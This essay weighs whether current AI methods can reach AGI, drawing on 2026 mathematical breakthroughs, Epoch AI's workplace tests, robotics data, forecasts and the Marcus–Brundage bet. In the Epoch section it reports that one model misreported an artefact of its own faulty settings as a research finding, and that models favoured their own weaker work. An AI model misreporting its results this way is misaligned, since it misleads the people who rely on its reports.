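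The job should include at least one skill the model lacked at the start, such as controlling an unfamiliar machine by feel. Otherwise the test would mostly measure how well each copy remembers information. The researchers would also have to check that the second copy's new knowledge was in its weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) sets out a way to check this for facts. It trains a model on 20 facts, one at a time, and then asks the model about them without including them in the prompt. For comparison, the original model gets the same questions with the relevant fact in the prompt.

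The experiments of 2026 are much shorter than this. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent saw between 21 and 44 tasks in each environment. In the longest series, weight updates alone scored 33.1%, about the same as the 32.7% for the best use of context alone. Context was clearly ahead in the three shorter series. The environments also differed in other ways, so the number of tasks may not explain this pattern. Running one environment for several hundred tasks would show whether weight updates catch up as experience accumulates.

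## Original mathematics and everyday research work

In 2026 AI models settled several famous open problems in mathematics. Such problems are a good test of Chollet's comparison of language models to databases, because no training text contains the answers. On its strictest reading, the comparison implies that a model could not do any task without an equivalent in its training data. It is harder to say how new the models' methods were, since a model may reach an unknown answer by combining known steps.

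### More pairs than a grid

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing is chosen well. A point well inside a grid of whole-number coordinates has only 4 others at distance 1. It has 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², and 24 at distance √325, because 325 is 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15². Shrinking the grid until √325 becomes 1 gives each such point 24 neighbours at unit distance.

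Larger grids allow distances that occur in even more directions, so the number of pairs per point keeps rising, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that this limit on growth holds for every arrangement. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that some arrangements have at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The factor n^ε therefore reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, but any fixed ε above zero refutes the conjecture.

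A grid point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi. There are many richer number systems, called number fields, and each has a degree, which is roughly the number of independent components in its numbers. Erdős enlarged the grid within one system, whereas the model kept the size of the region fixed and used number fields of higher and higher degree. Letting the degree grow was new, but most of the other ingredients were already in the literature, including a method from the 1960s that produces an endless sequence of suitable fields.

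Experts had reasons not to take that step. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the proof, shows that any single richer field gives essentially the same count as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample and thought of raising the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Thomas Bloom says few people were seriously trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed.

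Opinions of the result differed mostly in emphasis. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one, though nobody had a reason to.

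In the collection by Alon and colleagues, Timothy Gowers offers a way to make the disagreement more precise by measuring a proof's difficulty in terms of the hints an expert would need. If the hints take k bits and the remaining work takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since an expert without hints could try all 2^k possibilities, which is about a thousand for ten bits and a billion for thirty. Gowers guesses that this proof needs only a few hints, namely to look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and let the degree grow. On this scale, recombination and invention differ in degree, because an idea that is new in kind would need a longer hint than one that a system can find with wide knowledge and a lot of patience.

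### A map that only works nearby

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. The coordinates can be complex numbers. The Jacobian determinant describes what the map does close to each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points close enough together land in different places. The conjecture was that distant points must then land in different places too, so that another polynomial map could reverse the first. With one coordinate this is easy to prove, because only maps whose graphs are straight lines meet the condition.

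In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three coordinates. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

first = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
second = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, at the second point, xy = −3/2 and u = −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

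The mathematician Terence Tao explained the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. For a map of this kind, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, but a general polynomial of the map's degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks brute force would be highly unlikely to find the map.

The central idea of the later explanation uses school algebra. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). Someone who sees only the cubic cannot tell which factor was the linear one, which is why three points can land in the same place. But if the two original polynomials have no root in common, changing them slightly does not cause this confusion. The remaining difficulty is to find a set of such pairs that has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space.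 Tao shows that one exists but has no completely satisfying geometric reason for it.

The formula therefore combines familiar ingredients in a surprising way. People worked out this explanation after they had the formula, so it doesn't show how the AI found it. A person also chose the problem. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The conjecture remains open for two coordinates.

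### Against the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem asks whether a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables can all hold at once. Each condition has three parts, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about a billion when n is 30. Better algorithms reduce the exponent to a fraction of n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that no algorithm can reduce the exponent below cn, where c is a fixed number above zero.

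In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm and a machine-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from less important factors, the number of steps is 2 to the power of

constant × n × log log n / √(log n)

If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the exponent is 0.75n when n is 2⁶⁴, 0.5n when n is 2²⁵⁶ and 0.31n when n is 2¹⁰²⁴. This fraction of n falls very slowly but eventually drops below any fixed c.

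Nobody will use the algorithm in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that it tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result matters because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true.

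The method's originality is less clear than in the other two cases. Human experts posted simpler proofs within two days, which suggests that the argument was close to ideas they already had. Anthropic also had its own refutation. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Two companies' models reaching the same result in the same month is easier to explain if known techniques had already brought it within reach, though no person had found it in 27 years.

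Most published work on the unit distance problem and on this one favoured the wrong answer. Erdős had written for decades that his conjecture was true, and researchers had built whole programmes on the assumption that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. A model that retrieved the nearest stored opinion would have agreed with them. This is strong evidence against the strict claim that models work like databases, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that they recombine stored methods and cannot invent a new kind.

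Gowers was relieved in May that OpenAI's model had found a counterexample and not a proof, since a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof of Erdős's conjecture would probably have needed a major new idea. In December an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem with another counterexample, showing that some operators on an infinite-dimensional space map no closed subspace into itself except the trivial ones. But models are no longer limited to finding counterexamples, since the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in November.

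### What a 9% success rate shows

Famous results are a selected sample, so they don't show how often models fail. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

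A model that could solve only problems with equivalents in its training data would have scored close to zero, because these problems were unsolved and a correct proof is almost impossible to write by luck. However, the 9% includes partial progress, and some of the problems may have been open only because few people had worked on them. A human score would help put the result in context, but no mathematician has tried 4,000 problems from every part of mathematics.

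At this rate, a company can announce a steady stream of discoveries even though its model usually fails. If each problem had an independent 9% chance of being solved, a batch of 50 would produce at least one success 99% of the time. In the reflections collected by Alon and colleagues, Daniel Litt notes that the best autonomous AI results have come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. He contrasts this with the approach of human mathematicians, who choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply.

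That only works if someone can tell the successes from the failures. This is unusually easy in mathematics. A few minutes of arithmetic confirm the Jacobian counterexample, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with such proofs. Reinforcement learning on mathematics relies on the same easy checks.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement expresses the intended claim. Szeider did this for the 3-SAT result and found the statement correct, though its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's. Wood warns that for proofs in ordinary prose, it may often be easier for a model to convince people than to be right.

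### The work of a research organisation

Proof assistants cannot check most intellectual work. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the requirements it sets for its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model.

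The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that they may have met the easier requirements, so the score does not mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

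In one failure, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. In another, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models under test too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. The test also leaves out some successes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

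A second round followed in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

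Epoch is one small organisation, and it wrote both the tasks and the standard. The standard is also strict, because work that meets 90% of the requirements still fails. But Hong describes faults more serious than small slips. An agent that prefers its own inferior draft will not improve it much by revising.

### Generalisation, memory or feedback?

The same kind of system can refute a hypothesis that experts had relied on for decades and also mistake its own configuration error for a discovery. This is partly because a model has only its training and what the task supplies, without the memory of months of colleagues' comments that an employee has. The weakness is harder to see in mathematics, because an open problem can be stated in a few sentences and most of the useful background is in published papers.

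The Jacobian conjecture gave an example of knowledge frozen at training. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes an exchange with Claude a couple of days after the announcement. Asked what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, Claude replied that no counterexample existed. Its training data presumably ended before the discovery, and nothing in the conversation supplied the news.

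But a better memory would not have prevented the mistakes in the October test. Fable 5.1 already had the style examples, and recognizing that an empty answer may mean a wrong setting takes no knowledge of Epoch's habits.

A lack of feedback fits those cases better. A failed proof can show where it went wrong, but an article that emphasises the wrong result produces no error message. The lack of feedback could also explain why models relied on their first attempts at Epoch. On the unit distance problem, by contrast, OpenAI's model worked through ideas from many areas of mathematics before finding one that worked. Training on checkable problems rewards persistence, because a later attempt may earn the reward that the first one missed. That habit may not extend to work where no attempt is clearly right.

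But clear feedback is not always enough. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a machine-learning technique that was new to them, and compared the improvement with that from a technique in a recent paper the models had never seen. The agents could measure their results and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but they mostly failed to find the idea that would improve those results. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement in the paper. This evidence comes from a single technique, and experiments give slower and noisier feedback than checking a line of algebra.

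Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Textbooks explain what makes a good design, but people learn to recognise a good question by watching which ones turn out to matter, often years later, and feedback that slow is hard to train on.

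Missing feedback and missing generalisation are compatible explanations, because models need feedback in each new kind of work to the extent that their skills do not carry over. A system whose skills carried over perfectly from mathematics could judge when a first draft was doubtful without having been trained on drafts. People have the same limitation to some degree, since a fine mathematician may draw bad charts. The benjamintodd.org essay *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) argues that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check and are improving at those too. Fable's rise from 65% to 82% between the two Epoch rounds is consistent with that, if the rounds are comparable, but OpenAI's best model stayed at 65%.

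To separate the causes, Epoch could give one copy of a model a year of editors' comments to read and withhold them from another. If the copy with the comments did much better, that would suggest memory is a cause. Developers could also train a model on human judgements of half the tasks and test it on the other half, to see whether better judgement in one kind of work improves the rest.

### Twenty hours of driving lessons

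Critics also argue that, outside text and mathematics, deep learning needs much more data than people do to learn a skill. LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies have worked for years, with enormous amounts of driving data, to teach cars the same skill. He takes this as a reason to build world models.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries paying passengers in several American cities, and by September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. A person who takes 20 hours of driving lessons at 30 miles per hour covers 600 miles. Comparing the two figures exaggerates how much more practice Waymo's cars need, because most of their driverless miles were spent carrying passengers rather than learning, and because the company aims to be much safer than a new driver. The cars also rely on detailed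 maps and on sensors that people do not have. Waymo's success shows that a method that needs a lot of data can produce a reliable driver within a chosen area. It is much weaker evidence that such a system could learn to drive in an unfamiliar country as quickly as a teenager could.

The teenager has also had long preparation, since a sixteen-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has about 93,000 hours of experience with moving objects. The robot network V-JEPA 2 trained on about eleven times as many hours of video, and then on at most 62 hours of robot recordings, which is similar in scale to a course of driving lessons. But the robot could only move objects, while the teenager can also cook, ride a bicycle and load a dishwasher.

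Claims that AGI is near often leave out physical skill. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest Claude model "almost" AGI, but under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. If the definition includes everything people can learn to do, the evidence from robots weighs heavily against calling current systems AGI. That evidence does not show whether they need a new architecture or more experience of the physical world, because no company has yet collected nearly as much robot data as there is text on the web.

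## Predictions made by each side, and forecasts of AGI

Whether AGI needs a new architecture also affects when it might arrive. If current methods are enough, forecasters can extend the trends in computing power, research effort and test results. If a new discovery is needed, the date depends mostly on when someone makes it, and those trends are less useful for predicting that.

### A forecast that allows for both answers

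A forecaster who does not know which answer is right can combine them. If p is the probability that the recipe is enough:

chance of AGI by a given year = p × (chance if the recipe is enough) + (1 − p) × (chance if a discovery is missing)

The date of an unknown discovery is hard to predict. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer dates from 2017, so the median wait for an equally important invention is nine more years. In a common version of the rule, the chance of finding it within t years, after a wait of a years, is t/(a + t). With a = 9, the chance is 25% within three years, 50% within nine and 90% within 81.

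The table below starts at the end of 2026 and allows two years to turn the discovery into AGI. The chances in the "recipe" column are invented for illustration.

| AGI by the end of | Recipe is enough | Discovery is missing | Combined, p = 80% | Combined, p = 50% | Combined, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 18% | 52% | 39% | 27% |
| 2035 | 85% | 44% | 77% | 64% | 52% |
| 2045 | 95% | 65% | 89% | 80% | 71% |

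For 2030, the forecasts under the two possibilities differ by 42 percentage points, so raising p by 10 points raises the overall forecast by about 4. The smaller this difference is, the less the dispute over architecture matters to a forecaster.

Alexander thinks they are close. This rule gives a 25% chance of a breakthrough as big as the transformer within three years, or one as big as deep learning within five. That is about when believers in language models expect AGI anyway. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, but the leading companies now have the computers to train a large version of a new design quickly.

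The argument's weakness is that its answer depends on which past invention one picks. Starting the wait in 2010, Alexander's date for modern deep learning, lowers the 18% in the table to 11%. Someone who thinks AGI needs an idea as basic as the multi-layer network, which Alexander dates to 1967, would get a median wait of 59 years. The rule also assumes that one discovery will be enough.

### What the critics predicted

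In May 2017 Chollet wrote on the Keras Blog that deep learning models could not do "anything that requires reasoning—like programming, or applying the scientific method", "no matter how much data you throw at them". He was wrong about programming, but his claim about the scientific method is less clear-cut. Models have proved new theorems and are speeding up AI research, but in Epoch AI's tests one of them treated an effect of its own faulty settings as a finding.

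Chollet could reply that he was describing a single pass through a network, which current systems no longer rely on. Earlier in the same post, he limits a similar claim to "current deep learning techniques". But his sentence about data has no such limit, and the newer systems still learn by gradient descent.

Chollet later credited o3 with some fluid intelligence, but he has not given up his wider criticism. In October, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted his remark that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years." *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) dates the remark to 2024. Nobody can test this claim, because it compares what happened with what would have happened if researchers had worked on something else.

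Marcus has made one clearly correct prediction and one clearly wrong one. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. Marcus correctly bet against this in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. Musk had not said how to measure "smarter", but no system in 2025 was better than every person at most intellectual work.

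Marcus's failed prediction was about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee how well AI would soon do at it. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy" (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Marcus can still argue that success in mathematics is not general intelligence, but the forecast he dismissed was about mathematics.

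LeCun's best-known forecast, which he gave to the news agency AFP in February 2025, is that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The word "just" makes this hard to refute. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, tools and memory, so if one of their systems reached human level, LeCun could still say that scaling alone had not done it.

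In January 2026 he said that language models succeed because "language is easy", according to Fortune (2026). That explains fluent conversation better than it explains the year's mathematical proofs, which are also text but which few people would have called easy to write.

### What the optimists predicted

Some people have claimed that AGI, or most of it, has already arrived. In 2023 the Google researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that its most important parts "have already been achieved by the current generation" of language models, including ChatGPT. *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* quotes the passage and objects that very few researchers agree. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 27 points out of 100, which also counts against the claim, though Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could give some abilities more weight than others. The claims Huang and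 Brockman made in September 2026 are equally hard to assess because they didn't define AGI.

Forecasts about the near future are also often too vague to be proved wrong. By March 2025, according to Fortune, Amodei had said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". Few people would say it had come by early December 2026, but "could" allows for that. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", which almost any progress would confirm.

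More specific forecasts have mostly come true late or not at all. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and marked four of them as missed:

- Radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks).
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Musk).
- AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Amodei).
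- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Altman).

The one prediction that came true was a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Five predictions are too few for a reliable success rate, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are likely to be bold.

Todd compared a wider range of forecasts with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026 and concluded that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were the main exception. Their predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months.

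The forecasts were far off. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

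Most of these forecasts are about test scores and company revenue, which are much narrower than AGI. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Todd's figures are compatible with the view that deep learning lacks something general intelligence needs, but they are hard to reconcile with a 2024 prediction that models would soon stop improving.

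### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Marcus has tried several times to turn the dispute into bets. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over his forecast of AGI. On 30 December 2024 Marcus agreed a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

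- Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or invented details.
- Read a new novel and answer questions about the plot and characters that go beyond the literal text.
- Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without made-up facts.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
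- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language.
- Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction.
- Write screenplays that could win an Oscar.
- Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries".
- Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

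The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average (20,000/22,000). They warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

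They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten separate systems would not count. Each task should take no more than about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges will decide. The list leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

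Shortly after the bet was announced, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). That forecast predates nearly all of the progress described here, and as of December 2026 the bet has a year left.

Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the ten tasks. Three of the tasks are to produce a prize-worthy book, a prize-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. Even if AI manages the other seven, he needs it to succeed at at least one of these three. If each had an independent 30% chance, his chance of winning would be 66%. If AI failed at one of the seven, he would need two of the three, and his chance would fall to 22%.

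The discoveries are probably his best hope. The judges would have to decide whether results in pure mathematics count as scientific discoveries, and whether they shift a paradigm. Bubeck's comment that the unit distance proof contained nothing fundamentally new would help Marcus. GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for the video-game task, though its games are much simpler than commercial ones. For the proof task, a clarification suggests testing the system on 20 papers from different areas, all of which it must convert correctly.

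### What researchers expect

In the most widely quoted survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, questioned 475 people for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About 67% of those surveyed worked mainly in universities and 19% in company research, and 53% were in North America.

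The result shows that many researchers had doubts in early 2025, but it is less precise than it seems. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If the share for AGI was similar, the 76% is based on roughly 150 to 260 responses. The wording also doesn't specify whether "scaling up" includes new kinds of reinforcement learning or better memory. Amodei could answer "unlikely" if the phrase meant only larger models and more text.

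Respondents also leaned towards a hybrid design. Almost 62% thought at least half of a system's techniques would need to be symbolic for it to reach human-level reasoning. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the report's panel of experts listed continual learning and episodic memory among the gaps in current systems. According to Fortune, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly said in January 2026 that AGI still required continual learning, better long-term memory and better planning.

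The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later survey, from spring 2026, that asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel when AGI would arrive and what might enable or block it. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. The median answer was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), which compares three groups of forecasters. The table's "discovery" column suggests an earlier date, since it passes 50% in 2037.

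Lee contrasts the panel with the *State of AI Report 2026*, in which the investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee asks how Benaich, who grades his own forecasts every year, will grade this one. Benaich recently counted two of his previous ten forecasts as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on any of these dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that small changes in wording can change forecasters' answers greatly, and that experts have no track record of forecasting AGI itself. In a 2023 survey, the median researcher gave machines a 50% chance of reaching human-level intelligence by 2047. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters had shortened its estimates in recent years, but that none was especially reliable. The survey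 whose forecast for mathematics was decades too late is a reason to distrust late dates, though mathematics may have been unusually easy to automate.

### If AI helps to find the missing piece

AI could also speed up the search for a new architecture. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

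The estimate rests partly on an index of many test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an increase of 1.9 times on this index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

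METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier level. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in the next year. In an extrapolation by Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

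Suppose AI also doubled the pace of the search for a new architecture. Two years of searching would then cover what would otherwise take four, and the chance of AGI by 2030 if a discovery is still needed would rise from 18% to 31%. With the "recipe" column unchanged, the gap would shrink from 42 points to 29, so the date of AGI would depend less on which side is right about architecture. Today's models might help to invent a system that reaches AGI even if they fall short of it themselves.

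But the search may not speed up as much as the work METR measured. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree, argues that faster coding speeds up research by less than it increases the amount of code written. If a researcher spends half the time coding and the other half having ideas and deciding which to test, and AI makes only the coding eight times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 56%, of the time it took before. The researcher then works 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace.

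Those are also the steps where models have done worst. In Owen and Bye's experiment, agents with plenty of computing time mostly failed to find a new machine-learning technique. The acceleration since 2024 may likewise be strongest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found the acceleration in several measures of ability but had little data outside programming and mathematics.

Companies may also use automated researchers for work other than finding a new architecture. Alexander expects the leading laboratories to try other designs only when scaling language models stops working. Until then, their automated researchers would mostly be used to improve current methods. Smaller firms that want a new architecture, such as Oak Lab and Core Automation, could use the same commercial models but would have far less computing power for experiments.

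How much AI can help researchers reach general intelligence also depends on what current models lack. If they lack only an efficient way to store memories, they may be able to design one, because developers can measure whether it works. If they lack the judgement to recognise a promising idea before it has been tested, they will be least useful in the search for what is missing, because that search requires the same judgement.
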